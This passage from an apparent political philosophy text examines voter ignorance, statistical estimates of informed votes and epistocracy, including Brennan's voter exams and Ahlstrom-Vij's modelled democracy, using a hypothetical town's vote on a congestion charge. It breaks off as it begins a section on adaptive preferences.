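John Zaller argued for a third explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), that people hold many, often conflicting, considerations and answer from whichever come to mind first. Ruth may say yes to the charge if she has just heard a radio item about asthma, and no if she has just paid a parking fine. She has real reasons both times, but she has never weighed them against each other. This also helps explain why the wording of a question matters so much. In a 1984 American survey, about a quarter of respondents asked about "welfare" said the country spent too little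 on it, compared with nearly two thirds of those asked about "assistance to the poor".

Unstable opinions do less damage to a count when they change independently of one another. Suppose that 200 of the town's residents might vote either way depending on the day. If each in effect tosses a coin, their combined vote will rarely be more than about 15 away from 100, which is too small a shift to reverse the charge's 190-vote defeat. But if all 200 hear the same radio item on the morning of the vote, it could move most of them in the same direction.

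### Why people do not find out more

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs argued that ignorance is usually a sensible choice, because one vote hardly ever changes the result. Suppose the right decision on the charge is worth £600 to Ruth, and each of the other 999 voters is equally likely to vote either way. Her vote has about a 1 in 40 chance of deciding the result, so perfect information would be worth about £15 to her. If each of the others has a 40.5 per cent chance of voting for the charge, her chance falls to less than one in a billion. Spending an evening reading the council's report would then be a waste of time, unless she enjoys it.

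A well-known problem with the theory is that, by the same reasoning, Ruth should not vote. Millions of people vote anyway, out of duty or interest, and these motives could also lead them to learn something about politics. People also pick up a good deal of political information without any special effort, as Ruth learned how late the buses run by waiting for them.

Downs's theory explains why voters make mistakes, but not why they make the same ones. Bryan Caplan, who challenged Estlund over the authority of economists, argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that people enjoy some beliefs more than others, and keep the enjoyable ones when being wrong does them no harm. Ruth may like being angry with private operators. If her mistake cost her £600, she would check it, but as a voter she loses almost nothing by being wrong. Caplan calls this "rational irrationality".

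Caplan's evidence came from a 1996 survey that asked 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists the same questions about the economy. The public was more pessimistic than the economists, and more suspicious of markets and foreign trade. Caplan found that differences in income, job security and ideology explained only a small part of the gap. He attributed most of the rest to economic knowledge. This assumes that the economists were right and that nothing else about people who become economists explains their views. Few people would dispute that economists are right about whether the economy has grown, but it is harder to accept that they are right about how much inequality to tolerate.

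### How to estimate an informed vote

Caplan's comparison is one way of estimating an information effect, which is the estimated difference between how people vote and how similar but better informed people vote. Statisticians usually start from a survey that records each person's vote, her knowledge and such characteristics as age, sex, income and schooling. A simple version of the model is

P = K × I + (1 − K) × U

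Here P is the chance that a person votes yes, and K is her score on the knowledge test, from 0 to 1. I is the chance that a fully informed person with her characteristics would vote yes, and U is the same chance for a fully uninformed one. The statistician estimates I and U from the survey, sets K to 1 for everybody, and adds up the results.

In the town, he has divided residents into group A, who left school by 18, and group B, who went to university:

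| | Informed | Uninformed | Actual votes for | Estimated votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 150 people, 60% for | 450 people, 30% for | 90 + 135 = 225 | 60% of 600 = 360 |
| Group B | 300 people, 50% for | 100 people, 30% for | 150 + 30 = 180 | 50% of 400 = 200 |
| Town | 450 people | 550 people | 405 | 560 |

He gets 560 by assuming that the uninformed members of each group would vote like its informed members. Group A supplies 135 of the 155 extra votes because most of its members are uninformed. The result also depends on grouping residents by schooling. Of all 450 informed residents, 240 support the charge, or about 53 per cent, so a statistician who ignored schooling would have announced 533.

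The main weakness of the method is that informed and uninformed people may differ in ways the survey did not record. Some members of group A may have read the council's report because they have asthmatic children, and they would have supported the charge anyway. Neighbours without asthmatic children might not support it even after reading the report. If only half of the gap between informed and uninformed people in each group is due to knowledge, the uninformed would move only halfway, the estimate would be 405 + 77.5, or about 483, and the charge would fail. It passes only if knowledge accounts for at least 62 per cent of the gap. The 1,000 answers in the survey are the same whether the true figure is 50 per cent or 100, so the decision about the charge depends on an assumption that the statistician cannot test with his data.

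### Estimates from real elections

Larry Bartels applied this method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 in *Uninformed votes* (1996). He measured knowledge by interviewers' ratings of how informed each person was. On average, a voter's estimated chance of choosing a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been if she had been fully informed. Many, but not all, of these differences cancelled out in the national result. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have done with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost two points better, and several presidential elections have been decided by smaller margins.

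Bartels also describes this result in *How smart is the American voter?*, where he says that voters' actual choices were about halfway between those they would have made with full information and those they would have made by tossing coins. This gives Estlund some support, since halfway is better than a coin toss. But this support assumes that full information leads to the better choice, and it rests on the same untested assumption as the 560. Matthew Levendusky argued in 2011 that such studies confuse the effects of knowledge with the effects of whatever leads people to acquire it. When he tried to separate the two, he found that information made much less difference.

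Scott Althaus used similar methods on opinions about policy in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*. His analysis of surveys from 1988 and 1992 suggests that the public opinion they measure often does not reflect the interests of the people it is supposed to represent, because some groups know less than others and their opinions are less likely to be the ones their members would hold if informed. He estimated that the public looked more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed.

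Knowledge may push people in opposite directions. More Americans supported President George W. Bush's 2001 tax cut than opposed it, but Bartels found that better informed respondents were more likely to dislike it and concluded that its lead in the polls was entirely due to ignorance. In the same survey, however, the better informed Republicans and conservatives were, the more they supported the cut. Someone who estimates a single effect of knowledge for the whole public would miss this, and might conclude that most people would oppose the tax cut if they were informed, when that result owed much to the politics of the people who follow the news.

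### Giving people the facts

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving facts to people chosen at random, who should then resemble the people not given them. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, did this with facts about particular policies, such as whether crime was rising or falling and how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid. He found that learning such facts significantly influenced people's judgements, and that many Americans held views they would not have held if they had known the facts.

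Gilens also found that measures of general political knowledge do not adequately capture this effect, and that new facts about a policy had the most influence on people who already knew a lot about politics. So a statistician who uses a civics quiz to classify the town's residents may count the wrong people as informed. Someone who can name every cabinet minister may share Ruth's mistake about the private operator, and may be quicker than she is to change his mind when he learns the truth.

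The council could use the same design to check the estimate of 560. It could post the leaflet to half of the uninformed residents, chosen at random, and ask all of them how they would vote. If support among those who got the leaflet rose from 30 to 45 per cent in group A and from 30 to 40 per cent in group B, the leaflet would have closed half of each gap, and the estimate would fall to about 483. This would replace a guess about the size of the effect with a measurement, though some doubt would remain because a leaflet does not contain everything that informed residents know.

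The experiments also support counting people's current preferences as they are in one respect. Some people's opinions change when they learn facts that cost very little to provide, so a government that has those facts can give them to voters and then count what the voters want.

### Shortcuts

Many voters may not need the facts, because they can copy somebody who has them. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, studied five complicated insurance proposals that Californians voted on in 1988, when insurers, trial lawyers and consumer groups each backed rival schemes. He asked 339 people leaving polling stations in Los Angeles County what the proposals contained and which ones the insurance industry supported. People who knew little about the contents but knew where the industry stood voted much as well-informed people did.

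The same thing could happen in the town. A resident who has never opened the council's report may know that the parking company opposes the charge and the children's hospital supports it, and vote on that basis. If most uninformed residents did this, the statistician would have little to correct. The table shows that either they have not done this or the endorsements they follow lead them to vote differently than they would if they were informed.

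Lupia's knowledge scale gave higher scores to people who left questions unanswered, so it is not clear how well informed the "well informed" voters were. Voting like an informed person also does not guarantee that one's vote matches one's own wishes. In California's 2008 vote on Proposition 7, a renewable energy measure, people who knew the basic facts about it were no better than others at voting in line with their policy preferences.

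Some shortcuts are also unreliable. During the 1976 campaign, President Gerald Ford tried to eat a tamale without taking off the corn husk. The political scientist Samuel Popkin thought Mexican American voters could reasonably treat such mistakes as a test of whether a candidate understood them. Bartels asks whether they would have been right to infer that Ford cared less about their concerns than his rival Ronald Reagan did. "I have no idea, and neither does Popkin," he writes. A shortcut helps only if it is connected to what the voter cares about, and an uninformed voter will have trouble telling whether it is. For example, Ruth may distrust the children's hospital because she thinks the private operator has paid it.

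### When mistakes cancel out

A large group of voters may judge well even if individual voters get things wrong. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined more than a thousand survey questions that pollsters had repeated in the same words over about fifty years. Collective opinion did not change significantly on more than half of them. Where it did, they found that the change was usually a sensible response to events. They thought random errors in individual answers cancelled out and left a stable and meaningful average.

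This can work well even when ignorant voters outnumber informed ones by more than two to one. Suppose that in another town only 300 of the 1,000 voters know anything about a proposal, and 180 of these support it. The other 700 vote by tossing a coin. On average the proposal will get about 530 votes, and about 99 times out of 100 it will get more than 500, so the informed voters nearly always decide the result.

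But a small shared error is enough to prevent this. If a rumour lowers each of the 700 voters' chance of voting yes from 50 to 45 per cent, the proposal can expect only 495 votes and will probably fail. The six elections Bartels studied suggest that errors cancel only in part. In Ruth's town they do not cancel at all, because uninformed voters in both groups oppose the charge by 70 to 30.

Condorcet's jury theorem promises more than this, and three voters are enough to show how it works. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. So the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 such voters the figure is about 98 per cent. In general, for an odd number n of voters who are each right with probability p, the majority's chance is the sum of

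C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

It is doubtful that the theorem's conditions hold in a vote on public policy. Voters must be answering the same question, be right more often than not, and make their mistakes independently of one another. If everyone in a town takes their view from the same newspaper, and it is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is also right 60 per cent of the time, however many people vote. Voters must also choose the option they think is right, rather than, for example, voting to protest against the mayor.

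A rumour about a private operator can break two of these conditions at once, because it makes many people wrong, and for the same reason. The theorem still holds in a weaker form if voters influence one another a little, but the more voters share a source, the fewer independent opinions the town has.

Nicholas Miller looked for effects like Condorcet's in data from the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters. He used each voter's own opinions as the standard, so he did not have to decide what the right answer was. On each issue he simulated a referendum, in which people voted directly on the policy, and then an election, in which they voted for the candidate they believed shared their view. They were often mistaken about the candidates, but the two votes still gave much the same result. So voters can be badly informed about candidates and still elect roughly the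 ones they would have chosen had they known the candidates' positions. This supports those who want elections to transmit raw preferences, but it does not show whether the opinions on the issues were well founded, because Miller took them as given.

### Shark attacks and the election of 1916

Voters can judge a government by its results without knowing much about policy, and vote it out when things go badly. Political scientists call this retrospective voting, and Riker's minimal defence of elections depends on something like it. But it works poorly if voters punish governments for bad luck. Achen and Bartels claimed to have found that voters regularly punish governments for acts of God, according to the summary of their original paper in Marginal Revolution's *Blind Retrospection Electoral Responses To Drought, Flu, and Shark Attacks* (2012).

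Their most famous example comes from the summer of 1916, when sharks killed four people in or near the sea off New Jersey. Holidaymakers stayed away, and some resorts had three quarters of their rooms empty in high season. Achen and Bartels compared President Woodrow Wilson's share of the vote when he stood for re-election that November in the four counties that depended most on beach tourism with his share in the rest of the state, allowing for his 1912 vote and for the counties that party machines controlled. They estimated that the attacks reduced his share in the beach counties by about three percentage points.

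Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, compared all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012 with the presidential vote in each county. The president's party seemed to lose half a percentage point after an attack, a loss too small to distinguish from zero. Of ten versions of the analysis, six showed a loss for the incumbent party and four a gain. None of these effects was larger than one point, and only one was statistically significant. If sharks had no effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 40 per cent of the time.

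Fowler and Hall also doubted the original finding. Coastal counties differ from inland ones in many ways, so their votes often move differently for reasons unconnected with sharks. To see how often, they repeated the comparison nearly 600 times in states and years without a shark attack. In 32 per cent of these cases they found an effect as large as the one in New Jersey, and in 27 per cent the effect was statistically significant. A sound test would have given a significant result only about 5 per cent of the time.

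Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks in general affect elections. In 1916 the attacks did serious economic damage and people explicitly blamed the president, and neither is true of most attacks. They also defended leaving Essex County out of their comparison. Its Democratic boss had fallen out with Wilson and worked against him in 1912, so Wilson's vote there that year was a poor guide to the vote he should have expected in 1916. Adding Essex, they pointed out, makes the estimated effect slightly larger but less precise. As for the 600 comparisons, they were not surprised that Texas counties on the Gulf of Mexico vote differently from the rest of the state, and said that this does not show that sharks made no difference in New Jersey.

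They are right that 97 mostly forgotten attacks cannot refute a claim about one notorious summer, but their answer to the 600 comparisons is weaker. If coastal counties often swing by three points for local reasons, a three-point swing in four counties is poor evidence that sharks were the reason in 1916. Historical evidence that people blamed Wilson makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't make the three-point estimate reliable. Researchers are still arguing about the case, and *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) returns to the losses in the tourist trade.

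Other evidence better supports the broader claim about blind voting. Achen and Bartels also studied droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century and concluded that voters punish governments for them most of the time, though the effect varied widely. Other findings of this kind have not held up well. One team reported that college football results influence elections, but Fowler and a colleague later argued that this was most likely a false positive.

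Voters may also have some reason to punish a government after a drought. Fowler and Hall cite the argument that voters can learn from disasters how well their leaders prepare for the unexpected. A mayor who let the reservoirs leak for three years is to blame for part of the water shortage, even though she did not cause the drought.

Elections can be useful even if voters sometimes punish politicians for events that politicians can't control. Suppose that bad mayors lose office 60 per cent of the time and good ones 30 per cent, and that a drought adds ten percentage points to both figures. Voters still dismiss bad mayors far more often than good ones, though some good mayors lose their jobs because of the drought and every mayor has slightly less reason to try. Dowding's reply to Riker's critics can hold in this case, but it would fail if voters blamed mayors mainly for the weather.

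### Whether informed votes are better votes

These studies show that many voters know little and that ignorance changes some votes in a consistent direction. Even if the statistician's assumption is also correct, and the charge would get 560 votes if everyone knew what the informed residents know, those 560 voters could still be wrong. He has compared some residents with others, and has no separate measure of whether the charge is a good idea. The informed residents also disagree with one another. In group A, 60 of the 150 oppose the charge, and in group B they split 150 to 150.

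*When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, an essay on the dangers of political ignorance, proposes a sensible test for such cases. If well-informed people clearly disagree about a policy's effects, supporting or opposing it should not by itself count as evidence of ignorance. On this test, Ruth's belief about the private operator is a mistake, because informed people agree about where the money goes. Her vote against the charge is not a mistake, and she could learn the truth and still vote that way for a reason that half of the informed people in group B would recognise.

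A further question is whether the informed vote would be better for the people who are now uninformed. In *The Impact of Information Effects*, a chapter of his book, Althaus notes that students of politics have tried and failed to find a way to tell when people's opinions conflict with their interests. Some, including Marx and Burke, thought that an observer could identify a group's interests regardless of what its members said they wanted. Anyone who rejects this has to rely on what the members would conclude, which brings back the difficulties of working out what Ruth would prefer on reflection.

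Statistical controls do not solve the problem, because two people who left school at the same age may still differ in some unrecorded way that makes the charge good for one and bad for the other. Perhaps most of the informed members of group A live beside a bus route and most of the uninformed members live two miles from one. Those beside the route can support the charge knowing that they won't have to pay it, but those who live far away would be voting to pay it if they did the same. Proposals to give informed people more votes, or to correct everyone else's, would therefore need evidence that informed people vote in others' interests as well as their own, which a survey that records only knowledge, schooling and votes does not provide.

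## Epistocracy and votes corrected for ignorance

Someone who trusts informed votes more than uninformed ones might want the law to treat the two differently. Estlund coined the word "epistocracy" for a system that gives more political power to people who know more. Its best-known defender, Jason Brennan, rejects Christiano's argument that unequal votes treat people as inferiors. Brennan thinks ignorant voters violate other people's rights when they decide for everyone.

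### A right to competent decisions

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, argues roughly as follows:

- Governments force their decisions on people, and these decisions can cost people their property, their liberty or their lives.
- People have a right that whoever makes such decisions should be competent and morally reasonable, and should decide in a competent and reasonable way. Brennan calls this the competence principle.
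- Many voters, and often whole electorates, fall short of this standard.
- So it is unjust to give every adult the vote, and less unjust to give it only to people who can show that they know enough.

Brennan supports the second step with three imaginary juries. One convicts without paying attention to the trial, another convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and a third convicts a man for being a Muslim. Brennan says it would be unjust to enforce any of these verdicts, even if most juries are good, this one did well in its other cases, or the defendant is guilty. Similarly, a doctor who lets a witchdoctor choose a drug by reading the letters in alphabet soup has wronged his patient even if the drug turns out to be the right one. Brennan then describes three electorates with the same faults as the juries. He thinks the people who must live under their choices, including children and the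 minority who voted carefully, have the same complaint as the defendant.

Estlund asked what makes the expert boss. Brennan answers that he claims only that ignorance disqualifies people from power, not that knowledge entitles anyone to it. In the town, the 125 residents of the centre who want the congestion charge could ask the uninformed voters who defeated it what makes them boss. Brennan's reply is good, but it supports less than some epistocrats propose. If Ruth's mistake disqualifies her, the council has a reason to ignore her vote, but not yet a reason to give her neighbour two votes or to count Ruth as a supporter of the charge.

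### Forms of epistocracy

John Stuart Mill proposed plural votes in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Nearly every adult would have at least one vote, but not people who lived on poor relief or could not read, write and do simple sums. Graduates would have two or more, as would foremen, bankers and members of the professions who had done their jobs for about three years. Anyone else could earn extra votes by passing a voluntary examination. Mill refused to give extra votes for wealth as such, and he did not want the people with extra votes to be able to outvote everybody else. Belgium used a similar system from 1893 to 1919, giving some men up to three votes for their property, family position or education. Mulligan defends votes weighted by competence in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*.

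In his article, Brennan instead discusses a voter examination, which he compares to a driving test. It would cover basic social science and facts about the candidates, and only people who passed could vote. In his book *Against Democracy* (2016), he also considers an epistocratic veto. Everyone would vote as now, and a council of people who had passed a demanding exam could block laws but not make them.

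Brennan described two more systems in the Los Angeles Times (2016). In an enfranchisement lottery, the government draws 10,000 citizens at random before each election, and only they may vote, once they have been trained. In what he called a "simulated oracle", now usually known as enlightened preference voting, every citizen votes, takes a test of political knowledge and supplies demographic information. Statisticians estimate what the population would have chosen if it were better informed, and that estimate becomes the result. This is the only one of these systems that gives legal force to counterfactual preferences rather than to the votes people actually cast.

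The town's figures show how much depends on the choice of system. Of the 450 informed residents, 240 support the charge, as do 165 of the 550 uninformed ones:

| Rule | For | Against | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 405 | 595 | Fails |
| Exam that only informed residents pass | 240 | 210 | Passes |
| Two votes for each informed resident | 645 | 805 | Fails |
| Eight votes for each informed resident | 2,085 | 2,065 | Passes |
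| Two votes for each graduate | 585 | 815 | Fails |
| Enlightened preference voting | 560 | 440 | Passes |

The charge would pass only if each informed resident had at least eight votes. That would give them 87 per cent of all votes, which Mill would not have allowed. Giving graduates extra votes would not pass it, however many they got, because 220 of the 400 graduates oppose it. An epistocratic council could do nothing, because it can only stop laws, and here the uninformed voters have prevented one from passing.

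In 1982 Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed that when a question has a right answer and voters judge independently, a group is most likely to choose correctly if it weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that voter's chance of being right. A voter who is right 90 per cent of the time gets about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60 per cent of the time. A voter who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, so her vote counts for the other side. But nobody can calculate p for a voter without a record of how often she has been right about such questions, and on most political questions people disagree about what the right answers were.

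### What happens to an uninformed ballot

Everyone may vote under enlightened preference voting, but the votes do not count equally. In the statistician's estimate of 560, the informed members of each group stand in for the whole group, so each of the 150 informed residents who left school by 18 counts as four people, and each of the 300 informed graduates as one and a third. The other 550 ballots have no effect. If all 550 had been cast for the charge, 790 people would have voted for it, but the estimate would still be 560.

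When votes are corrected for ignorance using graded test scores, opposition from uninformed people can raise the estimate of informed support for a proposal. Suppose equal numbers of people score 0, 50 and 100 per cent on the test, and 30, 40 and 60 per cent of them, respectively, support a proposal. The straight line that best fits these figures reaches 58.3 per cent at a perfect score, which is the estimate of informed support. If support among people who scored 0 falls to 20 per cent, the line becomes steeper and the estimate rises to 60 per cent. The curves that researchers usually fit can behave in the same way.

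### What officials would have to decide

Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, says that modelled democracy, his name for the system, is not a form of epistocracy because nobody loses the vote. As an example, he reruns Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union, treating the 2,194 respondents to a British Election Study survey as the whole electorate. Support for Remain rises from 49.4 per cent to 54.5 per cent when the model gives everyone the top score for knowledge.

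Officials would first have to choose the questions. The survey Ahlstrom-Vij used had six on political knowledge, and he dropped two because they were too easy to distinguish between people. His fully informed electorate is therefore one that would answer the other four correctly. He cites evidence that people who know a lot about one area of politics usually know a lot about others, so the choice of questions should not matter much. But Gilens found that general knowledge is a poor guide to whether people know the facts about a particular policy.

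Next, officials would have to choose the variables, which is only partly a statistical decision. A model that holds nothing about people constant gives everyone the same average correction, while one that holds all their attitudes constant leaves nothing for knowledge to change. So someone has to decide which of a person's characteristics should stay the same when she learns more. Ahlstrom-Vij would hold her religion and party constant, but not her authoritarian attitudes, because he thinks that learning about politics early in life can affect whether these develop.

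Finally, officials would have to choose a model. When Ahlstrom-Vij leaves out party and union membership, corrected support for Remain is 55.7 per cent. When he holds authoritarian attitudes constant, it is 51.9 per cent. He suggests averaging the results of all reasonable models, but officials would still have to decide which models are reasonable. Remain won 48.1 per cent in the actual referendum. Adding the smallest of his three corrections would give 50.6 per cent, and adding the largest would give 54.4 per cent. Officials would therefore have overturned 17.4 million votes for Leave, perhaps by a margin of about one point.

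Ahlstrom-Vij reports that, in simulations, informed voting would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones, but none of the six American presidential elections that Bartels studied. He expects the effects to grow as parties learn to appeal to the modelled voters instead of the actual ones.

### Whether informed preferences are the real ones

Ahlstrom-Vij does not think that correcting votes for ignorance would overrule the voters, because he holds that people's real preferences are their informed ones. He imagines a voter who picks a policy that cuts immigration because the voter wrongly thinks it will help the economy. When the voter learns that the policy hurt the economy, he regrets his vote more than he would regret a stranger's vote for the same policy. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that the voter acted against what he had preferred all along.

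Regret is good evidence of a mistaken vote when people have learned the facts and felt it. The voter wanted a strong economy and was mistaken about how to get one, like Fred, who asked for the wrong box. But a statistician cannot observe the regret of 155 people who have not yet learned the facts, and some of them might reasonably feel none if they did. Ruth, for example, might learn where the revenue goes and still be glad she voted no, because of the carers.

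If people's informed preferences are their real ones, it is not clear why we should correct only voters' preferences. A writer on Econlib (2008) who admires the method notes that economists could just as easily apply it to shoppers, by estimating what people would buy if they scored well on a test of consumer knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that shopping mostly affects the shopper, while voting affects everyone. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it concerns harm to other people, and it would apply equally if Ruth's real preference were the one on her ballot.

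He expects people to accept the results because they would feel heard. Each voter would have a long interview about her views instead of marking a ballot, and he cites research showing that people will obey decisions they dislike if they think the authorities listened to them. But that research concerns people who lost an argument. Ruth would tell the interviewer that she opposes the charge, and later read that she would support it if she were informed.

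### Whether an electorate is like a jury

The jury comparison explains why voters owe something to the people they govern, but it is weaker as an argument for a voter exam. A judge who finds that a jury has misbehaved can order a new trial with a different jury. A town has no second electorate, so it would have to screen all its voters in advance. A court that distrusts a jury can also let the defendant go, which usually harms nobody else. The town will harm somebody whether or not it charges for driving, because free driving exposes the children to fumes and a charge takes money from the carers.

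An exam would also enforce only part of Brennan's principle, which requires voters to be morally reasonable as well as informed. Martin, who wants to bar a religious minority from voting, would pass easily. *Finding the Epistocrats* points out that an exam cannot test whether someone is motivated to vote morally. An exam would also fail some people who vote sensibly. Brennan's example is Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but follows the advice of her clever and reasonable sister.

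Brennan grants, for the sake of argument, that reasonable people could object to any exam and that using one would therefore be unjust. But he compares it to the voting age, which he considers a real but minor injustice because it excludes some well-informed seventeen-year-olds. He thinks universal suffrage is worse because it resembles enforcing the verdicts of juries that everyone knows were incompetent. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog by law professors, notes that lack of political knowledge is the standard reason for denying children the vote and for testing immigrants before they can become citizens.

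The voting age excludes everyone for the same number of years, but an exam might exclude the same carer all her life because she never has a free evening to study for it. The citizenship test is closer to a voter exam, and Brennan has suggested using it as one. In a 2018 survey by the Woodrow Wilson National Fellowship Foundation, only about a third of Americans passed a test made up of its questions. More would pass if their vote depended on it, but nobody knows how many. Brennan accepts that he cannot show that an exam would lead to better government, and proposes trying it first in one American state.

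### The demographic objection

Estlund's demographic objection to Mill's plural votes is that educated people may share other characteristics, such as the biases of their race or class, that worsen their voting more than education improves it. Estlund claims only that a reasonable person could think so, which is enough to defeat a justification that must be acceptable to every qualified point of view.

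Brennan (2018), in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, replies that the prediction of bad results rests on questionable assumptions about voters. He argues that people do not generally vote for their own interests, so a well-off electorate would not simply favour the well off. If the exam excluded more poor people, he says, the injustice would lie in whatever kept them poor and badly taught, as it does when few poor people qualify as surgeons. This comparison works only if the exam picks out better voters as reliably as medical school picks out better surgeons.

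In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens argue that we have no reason to believe it does. They grant that knowledge makes a person more likely to vote for the better option, but it does not follow that knowledgeable people are more likely to do so than people who lack the knowledge. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, yet people who take them may have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people already at risk.

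Voters also choose whether to learn about politics, and their reasons for learning may affect how they vote. Suppose that knowing the parties' positions makes anyone 10 percentage points more likely to choose the better party. Keen partisans learn the positions because they enjoy arguing, and would otherwise choose the better party 40 per cent of the time. Other people don't learn them, and choose the better party 55 per cent of the time. The informed voters then choose the better party 50 per cent of the time, less often than the uninformed, although knowledge has improved the judgement of everyone who has it.

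An exam for voters could therefore make the result worse even if the people who passed were free of prejudice. Members of a poor minority might support a party because of its old links with trade unions, and that party might be the better choice in this election for unrelated reasons. If many of them failed the exam, the better party would lose votes. Ingham and Wiens accept that engineers should choose between designs for a bridge, because the other traits that set engineers apart have little effect on which design they prefer. Political choices are different, since income, religion and temperament all affect how people vote.

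Their conclusion is sceptical, and they do not claim that informed voters would do worse or that universal suffrage does better. If the town already restricted the vote, the same doubt would apply to a claim that letting everyone vote would improve its decisions. The objection therefore removes a reason for epistocracy without supplying one for democracy, so people who favour equal votes have to rely on arguments such as Waldron's and Christiano's. A post on 200 Proof Liberals (2020) adds that existing democracies do not treat all groups alike, because rich white people have more influence in practice than poor black people with the same vote. That is a good reason to reform campaign finance but a weak one for adding more inequality through electoral law.

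Statistical correction answers part of the objection. It gives each group its full weight however many of its members fail the test, so the poor do not count for less because fewer of them are informed. But Ingham and Wiens ask why, among people of the same age, income and schooling, some get perfect scores and others don't. Those who do may be more ambitious or conscientious, and these traits, which the survey may not record, may also affect their politics.

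Ahlstrom-Vij replies that statisticians should add any missing variable critics can name, and that critics who say only that something might be missing are asking for a certainty no electoral system can offer, since low turnout and badly drawn districts distort ordinary elections too. This is a fair answer to someone who objects to any possibility of error, but it is less convincing against Ingham and Wiens, who name particular traits that are hard to measure and ask only for some reason to think that the model's voters would choose better than the real ones.

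### Who sets the test

Some American states used to test voters. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 required a voter to read any section of it, understand the section when someone read it to him, or give a reasonable interpretation of it. The local registrar chose the section and judged the answer, so he could pass white applicants and fail black ones. Louisiana introduced a test in 1898 but exempted men who had been able to vote at the start of 1867, and their sons and grandsons. Black men in Louisiana could not yet vote at that time. The number of registered black voters in the state fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. Congress suspended literacy tests in much of the South in 1965, and within about two years the share of black adults registered in Mississippi rose from about 7 per cent to about 60 per cent.

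Brennan takes the danger of abuse seriously. In the Los Angeles Times, he proposes using a widely accepted existing test, or letting all citizens vote on what the test should contain, since they may know what makes a good voter even if they know little economics. He thinks epistocracy would work best in countries with little corruption, such as Denmark. In his earlier article, he writes that the countries that most need an exam are probably the least likely to run it well.

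Having a machine mark the same multiple-choice test for everyone would remove the registrar's discretion, which answers much of the worry about Mississippi. But a governing party could still choose questions that its opponents tend to get wrong. Parties can also abuse ordinary elections, for instance by drawing unfair districts, but people who lose the vote cannot use it against the officials who took it away. In Mississippi this lasted for 75 years. Enlightened preference voting turns nobody away, but officials could change the result by altering one variable, and no one at the polling station would notice.

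### Remedies that keep votes equal

Governments can reduce ignorance without altering the votes people cast. In Oregon, from 2010, panels of about 20 randomly chosen voters spent several days studying a proposal that was going to a referendum. They then wrote a page of findings, with arguments on each side, for the official pamphlet sent to every voter. Lafont wants mini-publics to work in much this way, informing other voters without deciding for them. A town could use its statistician in the same way. Cardiff University's *How to vote well* describes an online tool that estimates how a British voter would have voted if fully informed, and voters can ignore the estimate.

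*Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* defends unrestricted suffrage and puts more of the burden of competence on political parties. If every party on the ballot met its duty to be politically sound, voters would need to know much less to choose competently. But parties have to win over voters as they are, and a party that can win with an unsound promise has a reason to make one.

The law professor Ilya Somin offers a more radical alternative in *Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2013). Like Downs, he thinks voters stay ignorant because one vote hardly ever decides anything. He would therefore have governments do less, so that voters have less to keep track of, and move many of the remaining powers to smaller units. People could then choose between places by moving, which he calls foot voting. If Ruth is choosing between a town with a congestion charge and one without, her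 choice settles where she lives, so she has good reason to find out where the money goes.

Decentralisation would not necessarily make people better informed as voters. Ahlstrom-Vij cites studies in Philadelphia and Finland which found that people knew about as much about local as national politics, and one in Florida which found that they knew less about local politics. These findings don't undermine Somin's argument, because it relies on people choosing where to live, and they investigate a move more carefully than a vote. But moving is expensive, and Ruth's grandson and his school are in this town. Fumes also cross boundaries, so a neighbouring town could let its drivers pollute the air of people who had moved to get away from traffic.

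Somin's proposal is neutral on how to count votes, so someone who wants to count raw preferences could accept it, but it would reduce what those votes decide. If governments stopped regulating traffic, the 405 supporters of the charge would lose without a vote, and the 595 would lose the chance to change their minds. Voters would also have to approve the smaller government first, and they would have no more reason to study that question than any other.

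## Adaptive and manipulated preferences

Epistocrats want to correct for what voters do not know. Other critics of raw preferences worry more about how people came to want what they want. A well-informed person may have stopped wanting something only because she could never have it, or she may want something because an advertiser has worked on her fears. Imagine a village whose only school has never admitted girls. The council now asks all 500 adults whether to pay for evening classes for women. Anna, who is fifty, longed to go to school as a child. She no longer wants to, and she votes no, like most of the other women:

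| | For the classes | Against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Men | 120 | 130 | 250 |
| Village | 220 | 280 | 500 |

The proposal fails by 60 votes. The critics ask why Anna's vote should help deny her something the village has always denied her.

### Sour grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster analysed cases like Anna's in "Sour grapes", his chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If justice were only a matter of satisfying people's wants, keeping the grapes from him would be no loss. But he thinks they are sour because he cannot get them, so Elster thinks his preference is a poor reason for giving them to someone else. For Elster, an adaptive preference is one that a person has adjusted to her options without noticing, because it is painful to want what she cannot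 have.

Anna might have come to vote no in ways that are not adaptive:

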